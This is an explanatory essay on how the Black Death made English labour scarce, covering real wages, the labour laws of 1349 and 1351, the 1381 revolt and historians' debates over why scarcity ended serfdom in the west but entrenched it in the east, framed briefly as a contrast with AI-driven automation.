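# The Black Death, Workers' Bargaining Power and the Contrast with AI

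## How the plague made labor scarce, and what happened to wages

The Black Death, an epidemic of plague, killed roughly half the people of England in 1348 and 1349. Survivors could in time obtain better pay because fewer workers remained to farm the same land. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the episode as a contrast. They argue that if machines come to do nearly all work, labor will no longer be scarce, and workers will lose the leverage they had from being needed.

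### England before and after 1348

Ships from Gascony, in southwestern France, brought the disease to England in June 1348. It spread quickly that autumn, receded over the winter and crossed all of the British Isles in 1349, according to *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), a review of the research. Fleas carried the bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, from rats to people. The bubonic form killed 70 to 80% of those who developed it, generally within ten days.

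Nobody counted the dead at the time, so historians infer the toll from wills, tax documents, parish registers and court records. Estimates for Europe range from about 30 to 60% of the population, with an average of 40% across 274 localities. Mortality in England was higher. Jedwab and colleagues put it at around 55%, while *(In-kind) Wages and labour relations in the Middle Ages* (Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs, 2024) gives a range of 45 to 65%.

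Plague kept coming back for some two and a half centuries, and in many parts of Europe the population went on shrinking until about 1450. England had perhaps 5 million people in 1300 and 3 million in 1500. After a single epidemic, the population might have recovered quickly, because survivors with more land can raise more children.

The country was crowded when the plague struck. Peasants had divided their holdings until many families farmed five acres or less, often too little to live on. Those without enough land competed for paid work, which was plentiful only at harvest and threshing time. Failed harvests between 1315 and 1317 had caused the Great Famine. The Black Death then killed people but left fields, buildings and livestock largely intact, so economists treat it as an unusually clean case of a sudden fall in the number of workers.

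### Scarcity, bargaining power and indispensability

Labor is scarce when there are so few workers relative to land, tools and other inputs that one more worker would add much to output. Bargaining power is a worker's ability to get better terms by refusing work, leaving or organizing. It depends a good deal on the worker's outside option, the best alternative available to someone who refuses or leaves a job. Labor is indispensable when production would stop if workers as a group stopped working.

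In England in 1300, labor was abundant but indispensable. Lords could not bring in a harvest without reapers, but they could easily replace any one reaper who asked for more. The plague made labor scarce without changing how indispensable it was. Bargaining power changed later and less evenly than scarcity did, because a plowman who was hard to replace in 1355 might still face a legal limit on wages or have good reason to fear giving up a secure post.

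### What scarcity alone would do

A standard formula from economics isolates the effect of scarcity. Let total output Y depend on the amount of land T, the number of workers L and the general productivity of farming A:

Y = A·T^(1−b)·L^b

The exponent b, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to labor. Each additional worker has less land to work with and so adds less than the one before. If landowners compete for workers, they bid the wage w up to the amount that the last worker adds, which is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

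w = b·A·(T/L)^(1−b)

Suppose b is 0.5 and 40% of the workers die, while land and farming methods stay the same. Land per worker rises by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67. The wage is multiplied by the square root of 1.67, so it rises by about 29%. Rent per acre is (1−b)·A·(L/T)^b, which falls by about 23%. Total output also falls by 23%, but 40% fewer workers share it. The labor share, the part of total income paid for work, stays at 50% because the wage bill also falls by 23%, with fewer workers each earning a higher wage.

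These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions. With b at 0.7, the wage gain falls to 17%. With b at 0.5 and a death toll of 55%, it rises to 49%. In a related calculation for income per head, Jedwab and colleagues find that a 40% population loss would raise it by half only if land and other natural resources had a 75 to 80% share in production.

The constant labor share also results from the formula, which assumes that land and labor can replace each other with moderate ease (an elasticity of substitution of one). One estimate of this elasticity for England between 1200 and 1750 is 0.6. When the elasticity is below one, an input's share of income rises as it becomes scarcer, so the plague should have raised labor's share as well as the wage.

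The formula includes two of the three notions. Scarcity is the ratio T/L. Indispensability is the fact that output is zero when L is zero, however much land there is, which is as true for a population of 5 million as for one of 3 million. Bargaining power is absent because the formula rests on the assumption that employers compete and workers can move.

It also leaves out disruption, prices and law. An epidemic interrupts harvests and trade, and a smaller population supports smaller markets with less specialization, which lowers A. Employers paid wages in coin or grain, so the value of a worker's pay depended on prices as well as the amount received. The English government capped wages within a year of the plague's arrival.

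### The first years, and the day laborers

At first, real wages (pay measured by the goods it buys) fell, contrary to the formula's prediction. Crops went unharvested, building projects stopped, and consumer prices rose by 27% between 1348 and 1350. In the building-wage data that Jedwab and colleagues use, real wages fell by about 20% over two years for both skilled and unskilled workers.

Farm laborers who worked by the day did better than building workers. Clark (2007), in *The long march of history*, assembled series for English farm workers from 1209 to 1869 that cover their daily money wage, its purchasing power, and the implied output of one more day of labor. The average day wage rose from 0.13 shillings (about a penny and a half) in 1349 to 0.25 shillings (three pence) in 1350. Demand probably explains part of the difference from the building trades, since a landowner could postpone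 building a barn but not bringing in the grain.

In the working-paper version of *The long march of history*, Clark concluded that farming technology and the general efficiency of the economy stood still from 1250 to 1600, and that economic change in that period came entirely from shifts in population. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, also find no productivity growth before 1600 and a strong effect of plague on real wages. But their study is not fully independent of Clark's, because its main estimates rest on his day wages, as Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs (2025) point out in *The Commercialization of Labour Markets*.

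### Inflation and the delay until the 1370s

In *Before and After the Black Death*, a chapter of Dahlerup and Ingesman's *New Approaches to the History of Late Medieval and Early Modern Europe*, Munro called the idea that real wages rose abruptly after the plague one of the most common myths in European economic history. Munro argued that money wages rose, but that inflation offset most of the gain for a quarter of a century.

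An accounting identity, M·V = P·y, explains why prices rose. The stock of money M, multiplied by the speed V at which it changes hands, equals the price level P multiplied by real income y. The plague cut y sharply but left the coins in circulation, so prices had to rise unless people spent their money more slowly. Munro added other causes, including wartime taxes that drew coins out of hoards and survivors who spent sudden inheritances freely.

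Munro uses the wages of building workers in southern England and a price index that the economists Phelps Brown and Hopkins compiled in the 1950s for a basket of everyday goods. The figures for unskilled building laborers are below.

| Years | Money wage per day (pence) | Prices (1451–75 = 100) | Real wage (1451–75 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1336–40 | 1.8 | 94.3 | 48.2 |
| 1341–45 | 1.5 | 90.1 | 41.8 |
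| 1351–55 | 1.8 | 132.2 | 34.9 |
| 1361–65 | 3.0 | 146.6 | 51.4 |
| 1371–75 | 3.0 | 135.3 | 56.0 |
| 1376–80 | 3.0 | 110.6 | 69.5 |
| 1396–1400 | 3.0 | 110.8 | 68.0 |
| 1406–10 | 3.8 | 111.2 | 85.9 |

The laborer's money wage doubled between the early 1340s and the early 1360s, but real pay rose by less than a quarter. Then prices fell while the wage stayed at three pence, and within a few years real pay was two-thirds above its pre-plague level. Master masons and carpenters waited longer than their laborers for any gain, and their real wages did not regain the level of the mid-1330s until about the mid-1370s. On many rural estates, including Battle Abbey and most of the Bishop of Winchester's manors, craftsmen's money wages stayed at about four pence a day until some time between 1410 and 1425.

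*Wage-Stickiness, Monetary Changes, and Real Incomes in Late-Medieval England* (Munro, 2002) attributes the rise in real wages mainly to a combination of rigid money wages and falling prices. Labor scarcity may still have contributed. When prices fell in the 1330s, employers cut the craftsman's daily rate from four pence to three, but when prices fell after 1375, they did not or could not cut it. A shortage of workers is a plausible reason for the difference, although Munro's figures cannot prove it.

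### How many days did people work?

Estimating a worker's yearly income from a day wage requires knowing how many days the worker was employed. Economic historians have usually assumed 250 days of work a year. John Hatcher, a historian of medieval England, objected that work was not available on that many days, and that such an income would have made landless laborers richer than many peasants with land. He also pointed to evidence that medieval workers aimed to earn a certain sum and stopped working once they had it.

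Other evidence suggests that people worked fewer days a year after the plague, whether because they lacked work or because they chose leisure. Holidays falling on weekdays and Saturdays rose from between 20 and 27 a year before 1348 to around 40 by the mid-fifteenth century. Jedwab and colleagues cite an estimate that peasants worked 264 days a year under the population pressure of the late thirteenth century and 200 to 210 after the Black Death. If that estimate is right, a 50% rise in the day wage would have raised annual income by only about 16%.

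Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided having to guess how many days people worked each year by collecting 6,800 payments to unskilled men on annual contracts between 1260 and 1850. Many of these men received food and lodging as well as cash, and the study valued these benefits at the price of a fixed basket of goods that would keep one adult in modest respectability. Annual incomes rose after the plague, but far less than multiplying day wages by 250 days a year would imply. Even when incomes were at their medieval peak, an unskilled man would have struggled to support more than one other person. Labor's share of national income did rise markedly, as one would expect if land and labor were poor substitutes.

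Clark has defended the day wages. In *Malthus, wages, and preindustrial growth*, Clark, Cummins and Smith used the occupations in probate records to show that only about 60% of English workers were in farming in 1560–79, which fits a fairly prosperous country. In *Growth or stagnation?*, Clark tested, among other things, whether a much shorter medieval working year was possible, and concluded that farm output grew much less between 1200 and 1800 than the rival estimates imply. The probate evidence comes from two centuries after the plague, so it is better evidence of the general level of medieval incomes than of how fast they rose after 1348.

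Humphries and Weisdorf's method also has a weakness, because it assumes that men could move freely between day work and annual contracts. On that assumption, both groups earned about the same in a year, and any gap between the two kinds of pay must reflect days not worked. If annual workers could not easily move, the same gap would reflect their weaker bargaining power.

### The workers who waited

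The journalist Matthew Yglesias had used the Black Death in two books as an example of a disaster that raised living standards. In *I changed my mind* (2024), he wrote that new research cast serious doubt on this story because the gains took time to arrive and political institutions strongly influenced them. That description fits the 2024 paper by Claridge and colleagues, which appeared a month earlier.

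They used manorial accounts from 1270 to 1440 to study the *famuli*, the permanent workforce of plowmen, carters, shepherds and others on the farms that lords ran for themselves. These workers took most of their pay in grain, which the study values at market prices instead of substituting a standard basket. An earlier article, *It's not just about the money* (Claridge 2023), shows why the choice matters with the example of a carter at Peasenhall in Suffolk in 1296, whose annual pay comes to 19.73 shillings by the basket method and 37.51 shillings when the wheat and rye are valued at market prices.

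Average pay stayed between 19 and 29 shillings a year from the 1270s to the 1370s, so the generation that lived through the plague saw no significant improvement. Pay then rose to 41 shillings by the 1420s and 56 by the 1430s. A year's pay bought between 1.1 and 1.5 of the respectable baskets before 1370 and more than two in the fifteenth century.

Yet the *famuli*'s outside options had improved at once. Vacant holdings were cheap, and day work paid well. Before 1348 a day laborer needed 156 days' work to earn the value of a *famulus*'s yearly grain, but only 91 between 1349 and 1379. Claridge and colleagues offer two reasons why annual pay did not follow. The first is that employers acted together, backed by the new wage laws, and had some success in the 1350s. The second is that payment in grain was a form of insurance. While harvests were bad and prices high and erratic, a worker might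 sensibly prefer a guaranteed supply of food to a higher but irregular day wage. Payment in grain also made it harder to move, since a year's allowance could weigh more than half a ton. After the mid-1370s grain became cheap and its price steadier, so the insurance lost much of its value, and workers left or threatened to leave.

This change also left traces in how clerks recorded workers in the accounts. Before the late 1360s, clerks identified fewer than a fifth of the *famuli* by name and listed the rest by occupation. In the fifteenth century they named between 60 and 100% of them. After 1370 a named worker received about 32% more cash than an unnamed one in the same kind of job, a premium that did not exist before. Claridge and colleagues interpret the names as a sign of individual bargaining, which seems reasonable, though they concede that the upheaval of village communities may also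 have given clerks a reason to write names down.

Not all of these workers gained. In their 2025 paper, Claridge and colleagues compare weekly pay around 1300, from 433 accounts, with pay around 1400, from 85. The typical cash wage of harvest workers rose from 3 pence a week to 12. Carters, plowmen and shepherds got modest raises. Dairymaids' pay fell slightly, and the boys who scared birds and minded geese still earned about 3.5 pence. The version published in 2026, *The commercialization of labour markets*, concludes that a large group of workers had no real increase. Part of the doubling reported in the earlier paper came after 1400, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

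### Inequality

Higher wages and lower rents should narrow the gap between those who live by work and those who own land. The best evidence that they did comes from the economic historian Guido Alfani's work on Italy, which Jedwab and colleagues summarize. The richest tenth held 65 to 70% of wealth in the early fourteenth century and about 50% by 1450, though these figures come from only a few places, mainly in Tuscany and the lands of Savoy. For northern Italy, Alfani also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. It fell from 0.715 before the plague to 0.669 just after it and 0.609 in 1450.

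Higher wages allowed some poorer people to buy property. Alfani also stresses that so many deaths in a short time split large estates among several heirs, which would have reduced inequality even if wages had not changed. In Italy, inequality rose again in the sixteenth century as the population recovered. Comparable figures for England are lacking, but the number of great lords there fell from about 200 in 1300 to 60 in 1500, a steeper drop than the population's.

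### What historians now accept

Few historians doubt that English workers ended up better off. Even Munro, who rejected the idea of a sudden rise, was sure that real wages in the middle and later fifteenth century reached a peak far above any earlier one. Historians have moved toward the view that the gains came late. In this view, real pay fell in the first years after the plague, day laborers on farms and at harvest pulled ahead early, and most other workers gained little before the 1370s.

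The size of the gain is disputed. Building laborers' real wages and the average pay of the *famuli* both roughly doubled by the early fifteenth century, while the annual incomes estimated by Humphries and Weisdorf rose by less. Jedwab and colleagues accept that ordinary people's living standards rose, but warn that the wage series have serious limitations and that calling the period a "golden age" for workers may overstate the improvement.

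## The English labor laws and the revolt of 1381

When the plague made labor scarce, the English government tried to limit surviving workers' bargaining power and stop them from charging what their labor was now worth. Parliament could not meet during the epidemic, so Edward III's council issued the Ordinance of Labourers on 18 June 1349, with the harvest approaching. Parliament added the Statute of Labourers in February 1351.

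### The Ordinance of 1349

The Ames Foundation, which publishes sources in legal history, reproduces a full translation of the Ordinance. Its first clause applied to every able-bodied man and woman under sixty, free or serf, who had no trade, no land to farm and no current employer. They had to work for anyone who asked, at the wage customary in 1346–47 or the five or six years before. Lords had first claim on their own serfs and tenants, but could keep no more of them than they needed. If two witnesses proved that someone had refused, the sheriff or constables jailed that person until he or she found a guarantor.

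Under the second clause, a worker who left without permission or good reason before the agreed term ended went to prison, as did any employer who took the worker in. The third and fourth clauses dealt with pay. Anyone who gave, promised, demanded or accepted more than the old rate owed double the sum to whoever sued, and a lord who overpaid owed triple. Employers who had already promised higher wages no longer had to pay them.

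The fifth clause held craftsmen to the old rates. The sixth required sellers of food to charge a "reasonable" price, a looser standard than the one for wages. The seventh banned gifts to beggars who were fit to work. Together these rules made it illegal or harder for poor workers to hold out, quit, take a rival's offer or live on alms, which were most of their outside options.

Tribune's *How the Black Death Changed the World* reports an argument by Samuel Cohn, a historian of medieval revolts, that Europe's first labor laws came before wages rose significantly, while workers were still trying to catch up with prices. His argument fits the fall in English real wages between 1348 and 1350.

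### The Statute of 1351

By 1351 the Commons, who represented the counties and towns in parliament, were complaining that servants ignored the Ordinance and wanted two or three times the old pay. The Statute added exact rates and a system of enforcement. These are some of the limits in the translation on UMSL's *The Statute of Labourers, 1351*, a page from the University of Missouri–St. Louis:

| Work | Maximum pay (pence) |
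|---|---|
| Weeding or haymaking | 1 a day |
| Mowing | 5 an acre, or 5 a day |
| Reaping, first week of August | 2 a day |
| Reaping, second week of August | 3 a day |
| Threshing a quarter (eight bushels) of wheat or rye | 2½ |
| Master carpenter, Easter to Michaelmas | 3 a day |
| Master mason, Easter to Michaelmas | 4 a day |

Farm servants had to take work by the year or another customary term, which kept them out of better-paid day labor. Workers seeking a job had to carry their tools openly to a market town and agree on terms in public. Reapers could not ask for food or any other favor on top of their pay.

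Farm workers had to swear twice a year to obey the Statute. They could not leave their village for summer work elsewhere if they could find work at home at the legal wage. The Statute exempted harvest migrants from Staffordshire, Lancashire, Derbyshire and several upland and border districts. Workers who refused the oath faced at least three days in the stocks, or jail, and every village had to build stocks by Whitsun. Those who broke the oath faced forty days in prison the first time and three months the second. Sheriffs had to arrest workers who fled to another county, and justices could punish anyone who encouraged workers to resist.

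Historians disagree about how new these wage controls were. Christopher Dyer, drawing on W. O. Ault's research into village by-laws, argued that many villages had fixed harvest wages for decades before the plague. Bailey, in *The regulation of the rural market in waged labour in fourteenth-century England*, rechecked Ault's examples and found none from before 1348 that set a maximum wage. A few by-laws mention a penny a day with food, but they did so to stop anyone who could earn that much by reaping from gathering leftover grain instead. If anything, they imply a minimum wage. Bailey cites an estimate that hired workers did about 30% of productive work just before the plague, so the government was trying to control a large market that hardly anyone had regulated before.

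### Justices, constables and fines

The crown appointed 671 justices to enforce the laws in their first decade, according to Putnam's *The Enforcement of the Statutes of Labourers* (1908). Special justices of laborers did most of this work between 1352 and 1359, and justices of the peace later took over. Constables and bailiffs reported offenders, and local juries accused them under oath. The special justices' salaries came from the fines, which gave them a reason to convict.

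Taxpayers also stood to gain from the fines. From 1352 to 1354 the money went toward a tax that parliament had granted to the king, so fines paid by a village's workers could reduce what its taxpayers owed. Putnam found credits of £7,747 against a total tax of £114,767, and estimated that all the penalties, including arrears and the justices' pay, came to over £10,000. At three pence a day, £10,000 was 800,000 days' wages. The credits covered less than 7% of the tax nationally, but half of it in two cases. In Essex the justices' fines raised £710 in 1352, of which £675 went to impoverished villages, according to British History Online's *Analysis of some medieval tax assessments*.

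Collectors did not always pass the penalty money on. Colchester owed £26 in tax, while its offenders owed £84 in penalties. Its collectors collected about a third of the penalties, enough to cover the town's own tax, and refused to collect the rest, which would have helped a poorer town. *The Social Context of Statute of Labourers Enforcement* (Poos, 1983) cites an Essex case in which collectors declined to take 13 shillings and four pence from a shoemaker who had overcharged, and made the village's poor pay the full tax instead. In another Essex case, a group forcibly freed a mower named Walter Quapelet from the stocks.

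Court records also show how workers used their new bargaining power. In 1373, three Lincolnshire men mowed for eight pence an acre instead of the legal five. A year later, a man in the same county lured away a neighbor's servant with 13 shillings and four pence a year plus food. Also in 1374, twelve laborers from Bardney, Lincolnshire, together refused the abbot's legal wage and left town the same day to earn more elsewhere. *How the Black Death made life better* (Johnson) quotes their case. *Wages and earnings in late medieval England* (Penn and Dyer, 1990) uses enforcement records as evidence of what workers earned. Because these records mainly cover offenders, they are better evidence of how people broke the law than of how many obeyed it.

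Workers who ended up in the higher royal courts could lose heavily. Putnam examined 312 cases there from before 1377, nearly all about broken contracts. Judges were fairly even-handed and decided 13 of 17 points of law in favor of workers or the employers who had hired them away. Juries were not even-handed, and none of the 14 verdicts Putnam found went explicitly to a worker. One London laborer pleaded ill-treatment and unpaid wages but still had to pay damages of ten marks, more than 500 days' wages at three pence a day.

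### Did the laws hold wages down?

Putnam concluded that the laws did not keep pay at the old level, but for ten years kept it below what free competition would have produced. Putnam admitted that there was no direct way to prove this and that most economists took the opposite view.

Bailey (2025), in *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death*, accepts that the labor laws worked briefly in the early 1350s. Bailey thinks this was mainly because of the tax relief, and enforcement did weaken after the relief ended. A second major plague in 1361–62 made labor even scarcer. By the early 1370s, a carpenter's daily wage had risen from 3 pence to 4.3 pence.

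Enforcement depended on unpaid local people, many of whom seem to have been reluctant to do it. Bailey searched the records of about 640 court sessions on eight manors between 1350 and 1399. Lords ran these courts and employed a good deal of labor, so they had the means and the motive to use the Statute. Bailey found no public prosecutions under it on seven of the eight manors. Twelve years of Colchester's borough court records contained five cases. These results suggest that many employers preferred to pay more, or feared the trouble that prosecutions would cause, although historians had often assumed that the laws united employers.

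Employers also hid part of what they paid by adding food, drink and other payments in kind, for which the authorities seldom prosecuted them. John Hatcher found that even the carpenter who made the stocks at Knightsbridge, for workers who would not swear to obey the Statute, earned an illegal five and a half pence a day. If payments in kind were common, money wages in estate accounts understate what workers received, particularly while the justices were most active.

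Private lawsuits showed a different trend from public prosecutions. Bailey's study samples cases from the Court of Common Pleas, which heard disputes between individuals, for one law term in each of five years. Cases under the labor laws rose from 61 in 1355 to 272 in 1365, and there were still 241 in 1375. In about three-fifths of them, an employer accused a worker of leaving a job early, and in most of the rest, an employer accused another employer of taking the worker on. Where clerks noted the employer's occupation, nearly half of the employers were priests, chaplains or heads of small religious houses. The laws also strengthened workers' claims to unpaid wages, and on five rural manors that Bailey studied, workers brought two-thirds of the few lawsuits about employment.

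The historian Rodney Hilton used wage figures to argue that the Statute had some effect, in a passage that the Ames Foundation reprints. Measured in wheat, a farm laborer's pay rose by only 7% between 1340–59 and 1360–79, then by 48% in the next twenty years. Much of the later rise reflects cheaper grain. In money, the rate for threshing and winnowing on the Bishop of Winchester's estates rose most after 1360, about when enforcement slackened but also when plague returned.

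The laws probably slowed the rise in pay for a few years and then failed as a general limit on wages. They remained a risk for workers on annual contracts, whom employers could identify and sue, and whose pay lagged longest. Bailey's evidence that lords rarely used their own manor courts to hold down wages is hard to reconcile with the view of Claridge and colleagues that employers acted together.

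### The revolt of 1381

Between 1377 and 1380 parliament granted three poll taxes to pay for the war with France. The first took four pence from nearly everyone over fourteen, and the second varied with rank. The third averaged a shilling for each person over fifteen, about four days' pay for a building laborer. So many people evaded it that the number of recorded taxpayers fell by about a third from 1377. On 30 May 1381, villagers at Brentwood in Essex drove out officials who had come to investigate. Rebels from Essex and Kent entered London two weeks later.

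The name "Peasants' Revolt" is misleading, and it became popular only after John Richard Green used it in a history of England in 1874. Historians on the People of 1381 project have compiled about 28,000 records of events, places and participants, largely from the prosecutions that followed. They find rebels from every level of society below the aristocracy, and unrest well beyond the few counties that older accounts emphasize. The project's *People and Places* includes a profile of John Preston of Hadleigh in Suffolk, whom the authorities executed because of a petition.

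Richard II, who was fourteen, met a large group of rebels at Mile End, east of the city, on 14 June. According to the *Anonimalle Chronicle*, a contemporary account from York, they asked for an end to serfdom and a rent of four pence an acre. They also asked that nobody have to work for another person except by choice and under an agreed contract. The last demand would have abolished the Ordinance's requirement to accept work. The king agreed, and clerks began writing charters of freedom and pardon. Meanwhile, other rebels entered the Tower of London and killed the chancellor and the treasurer.

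At Smithfield the next day, Wat Tyler, the leader of the Kentish rebels, demanded freedom for all serfs, an end to every lordship except the king's, and the division of the church's property among laypeople. The mayor of London struck Tyler down during the meeting, and the crowd dispersed. The king revoked the charters on 2 July, and parliament later supported the decision. At least 1,500 rebels died, according to Surf Wiki's *Peasants' Revolt*.

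The rebels did win on taxation, since parliament granted no further poll tax that century. Fear of another rising may also have discouraged lords from adding new burdens, though this is hard to test. But serfdom and the labor controls survived in law. The 1388 Statute of Cambridge set national wage limits again and focused on workers who moved around or avoided full-time work.

### How serfdom declined

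Parliament never abolished serfdom, yet few serfs remained in England by 1500, mainly because lords were short of tenants as well as laborers. A serf who disliked the terms on one manor could leave, illegally, for another where the lord had empty land and cared little where newcomers came from. To keep their tenants, lords lowered rents and accepted cash instead of labor. They also let more land on leases, which based a tenant's obligations on a contract rather than on birth. Serfdom was already weaker before the plague than its legal definition suggests, since serfs' compulsory labor made up only about 10% of productive work.

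Raven's *Servile migration and seigniorial reaction in England* describes an older view that lords first responded to the plague by tightening serfdom, with the help of the labor laws. Hilton suggested that this pressure built up the anger behind the 1381 revolt. Bailey doubts that lords mounted a united campaign of this kind, and labor prosecutions are nearly absent from the lords' own courts, which supports this doubt. As a group, lords still had an interest in strict serfdom, but each could gain by taking in another's runaway serfs. Putnam suspected that some lords found this easier than suing to recover their own.

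The labor laws may have weakened serfdom. They applied to free and unfree workers alike, and Amor (2025) notes that they helped dissolve the old distinction between the two. Putnam found serfs who employed servants themselves and sued their own lords for taking those servants. The revolt showed how much people resented serfdom, but serfs fleeing their manors and lords competing for tenants probably did more to end it. Both had begun before 1381 and continued long after the king revoked the charters.

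### After the fifteenth century

The historians Ada Palmer and Eleanor Janega argue that the gains of peasants and craftsmen did not last through the following centuries. As Johnson summarizes their view, elites recovered a larger share of wealth and income, and workers' power shrank. Real wages did fall sharply in the sixteenth century, when England's population grew again and labor, though still indispensable, was no longer scarce.

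The law also continued to favor employers. Parliament kept revising the labor statutes, and their rules on idleness and vagrancy developed into the English poor laws. Judith Bennett, whom Bailey quotes, traces the basic principles of the 1351 Statute through employment law across the British Empire until about 1800. But serfdom did not return to England. A laborer in 1600 was legally free, as many of his ancestors in 1340 had not been, although his wages bought much less than a laborer's had in 1450.

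## Why scarce labor freed some workers and bound others

While serfdom faded in England, it spread east of the river Elbe, in what is now eastern Germany and Poland. Peasants there had been among the freest in Europe, but lords gradually took away their right to move and much of their land. This split in a continent that had lost so many people is hard to explain if scarcity alone gave workers power.

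### Postan's population model and Brenner's objection

The economic historian M. M. Postan explained the rise and fall of English serfdom mainly by population. In the thirteenth century, a growing number of families competed for limited land. Rents rose, and peasants accepted heavier labor services and fees to keep their holdings. After the plague, lords competed for tenants, so rents fell and lords gave up their controls over peasants. In this model, a peasant's freedom depends on supply and demand, much as rent does. Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie applied similar reasoning to southern France in later centuries.

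The historian Robert Brenner attacked both of them in 1976, in *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe*. He compared regions where population had moved in the same direction and found opposite results. The countryside around Paris was the most crowded in France in the thirteenth century, yet its peasants had won their freedom and nearly full ownership of their land by 1300. When population fell in the fourteenth century, lords in Catalonia tightened their control over peasants, and lords in Pomerania, Brandenburg, East Prussia and Poland eventually did the same.

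Brenner agreed that scarcity gave peasants a reason to demand freedom, but pointed out that it gave lords an equally good reason to refuse. A lord who had lost half his tenants could offer the rest better terms or stop them from leaving. Supply and demand cannot determine which happens, because lords bid against each other for tenants only if tenants can leave, and serfdom existed largely to prevent that.

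Brenner argued that the outcome depended on how well lords and peasants could each organize. Villagers in western Germany had spent generations managing common pastures and shared fields, and they used the institutions they had built for this to fix rents and elect their own magistrates. They recorded their gains in written charters. East of the Elbe, lords had led the settlement of the land. Villages there were smaller, usually had a single lord and no common land, and often had a headman who represented the lord. The one large peasant revolt in northeastern Germany, in East Prussia in 1525, centered on Samland, where older peasant communities had survived colonization. Without these details the argument would be circular, because the only evidence of the peasants' strength would be their victory.

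### Replies to Brenner, and the evidence from pollen

*The Brenner debate revisited* (2010) calls the dispute one of the defining controversies in economic history. Postan and John Hatcher replied in 1978 that they had never treated population as the only cause of change. The German historian Heide Wunder challenged Brenner's evidence, arguing that eastern villages also had working communal institutions. If Wunder is right, Brenner's explanation of why eastern peasants had less power is wrong, though his general point about power may still hold.

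The timing also makes it harder to link eastern serfdom to the plague. Brenner dated the beginning of serfdom there to the population decline of the late Middle Ages, but its consolidation to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when population was growing across Europe. Much could have happened in between that had nothing to do with the plague.

East and west may not even have suffered the same loss. Jedwab and colleagues report death rates of only 20 to 35% for central Europe and consider the evidence too thin for any estimate farther east. In a 2022 study in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*, Adam Izdebski and colleagues compared regions using fossil pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 present-day countries. Where many farmers die, grain pollen should decline and pollen from pasture plants and young trees should increase. They found this pattern in Scandinavia, France, southwestern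 Germany, Greece and central Italy. In much of central and eastern Europe, including Poland, farming continued or expanded.

Pollen measures land use rather than deaths, and survivors or migrants could have kept fields cultivated despite heavy mortality. But the result weakens Brenner's comparison of east and west, which depends on similar population losses. It also helps Postan, whose model would not predict better terms for Polish peasants if Poland had no great shortage of workers. The criticism applies less to Brenner's comparisons within western Europe, particularly the one between Paris and other crowded regions before the plague.

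### Domar on free land

The economist Evsey Domar had already argued that scarce labor could cause serfdom. Domar (1969) made this argument in *The Causes of Slavery*, a working paper that appeared the next year as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*. He started from Russia, where most peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a century later.

Suppose good land is so plentiful that any family can farm as much as it can work, and that a family grows 20 sacks of grain a year. No family will work for a landowner for less than 20 sacks, so the landowner has nothing left after paying wages. A government that wants to support a class of landowners can't do so just by giving them all the land, because they would still need workers and would bid wages up to nearly 20 sacks. It must also forbid peasants to move. A landowner can then pay a family the 10 sacks it needs to survive and keep the other 10.

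Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but not all three. Free peasants on free land become family farmers, as in the northern United States. Where land is free, landowners can live without working only through serfdom or slavery. Once land is scarce enough to command a rent, free peasants can support landowners who do not work, which is how Domar explained the decline of serfdom in western Europe before 1300.

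The Russian government needed the landowners as soldiers. Moscow spent 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595 at war with Sweden or Poland-Lithuania, and could not pay its army from taxes, so it gave fighting men estates. Meanwhile, peasants were leaving the central districts for better soil along the Volga, which Russia began to conquer in 1552. Magnates offered protection and privileges to lure away many of those who remained. The lesser landowners pressed for an end to this competition, and the state gradually abolished the peasants' right to move.

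Domar acknowledged that taking the government's behavior as given weakened his theory. Free land therefore neither guarantees serfdom nor is necessary for it. A fall in population makes peasants better off if they keep their freedom, but it also gives landowners more reason to take that freedom away. Domar admitted that the theory explained little about England after the Black Death, when land per worker rose sharply but serfdom did not return.

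### Two opposing effects of scarcity

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) modeled Postan's effect and Domar's together. Each employer starts with a worker and chooses how much to spend on "guns," which stand for anything that harms a worker who refuses, including guards, confiscated documents and courts that favor the employer. The employer then offers pay that depends on whether the work succeeds. A worker who refuses suffers the threatened harm and then takes the outside option. If the outside option is worth four pence and the harm is as bad as losing three, the worker will accept any offer worth at least a penny.

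In this model, employers who want more effort also use more coercion. An employer pays the worker only when the work succeeds, and a stronger threat reduces the pay needed for each success. Coercion thus saves the employer more when the worker tries hard and succeeds often.

Labor scarcity has two opposing effects on coercion. With fewer workers, less grain reaches the market and its price rises. Each worker's effort becomes more valuable, which encourages coercion. But scarcity also raises the wages that free employers or towns will pay a runaway. In the model, lords respond to these higher wages with milder threats, because a worker with a good alternative is expensive to motivate. The employer settles for less effort, so threats save less money.

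The result depends on the gap between the value of a successful worker's output and the worker's outside option. The invented figures below, in pence a week, show the direct effects of losing workers before employers adjust.

| Situation | Value of output | Outside option | Gap | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss of workers | 10 | 4 | 6 | — |
| After, with good alternatives | 12 | 8 | 4 | Falls |
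| After, with high grain prices and few alternatives | 15 | 5 | 10 | Rises |

Labor becomes scarcer by the same amount in the last two rows. The worker's outside option improves in both, but in the last row it improves by less than the value of the worker's output.

Coercion can also reinforce itself, since a runaway may end up with another coercive employer. If half of all runaways ended up with one, every extra penny of harm that employers in general threatened would lower a worker's outside option by a penny.

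Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the model to answer Brenner. They suggest that scarcity greatly improved peasants' outside options in western Europe, while in eastern Europe, demand from the west kept grain prices high and towns were too few and weak to offer much of an escape. They call this explanation plausible rather than proven, and Brenner's essay already contained objections to both the grain and the town arguments. Peasants in northwestern Germany grew grain for the same expanding markets but gained control of much of the trade. Few towns were large enough to absorb a region's serfs, guilds restricted who could work, and most runaways lacked the money or skills to set up in a craft.

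But VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* notes that Postan also saw vacant farms as an outside option, so a runaway did not need to reach a town. The competition among English lords for tenants fits the model poorly too, because Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that employers do not compete to attract workers into coerced jobs. The model also takes as given the cost of coercion, which depends on law and the state. Brenner thought lords and peasants were fighting over that cost.

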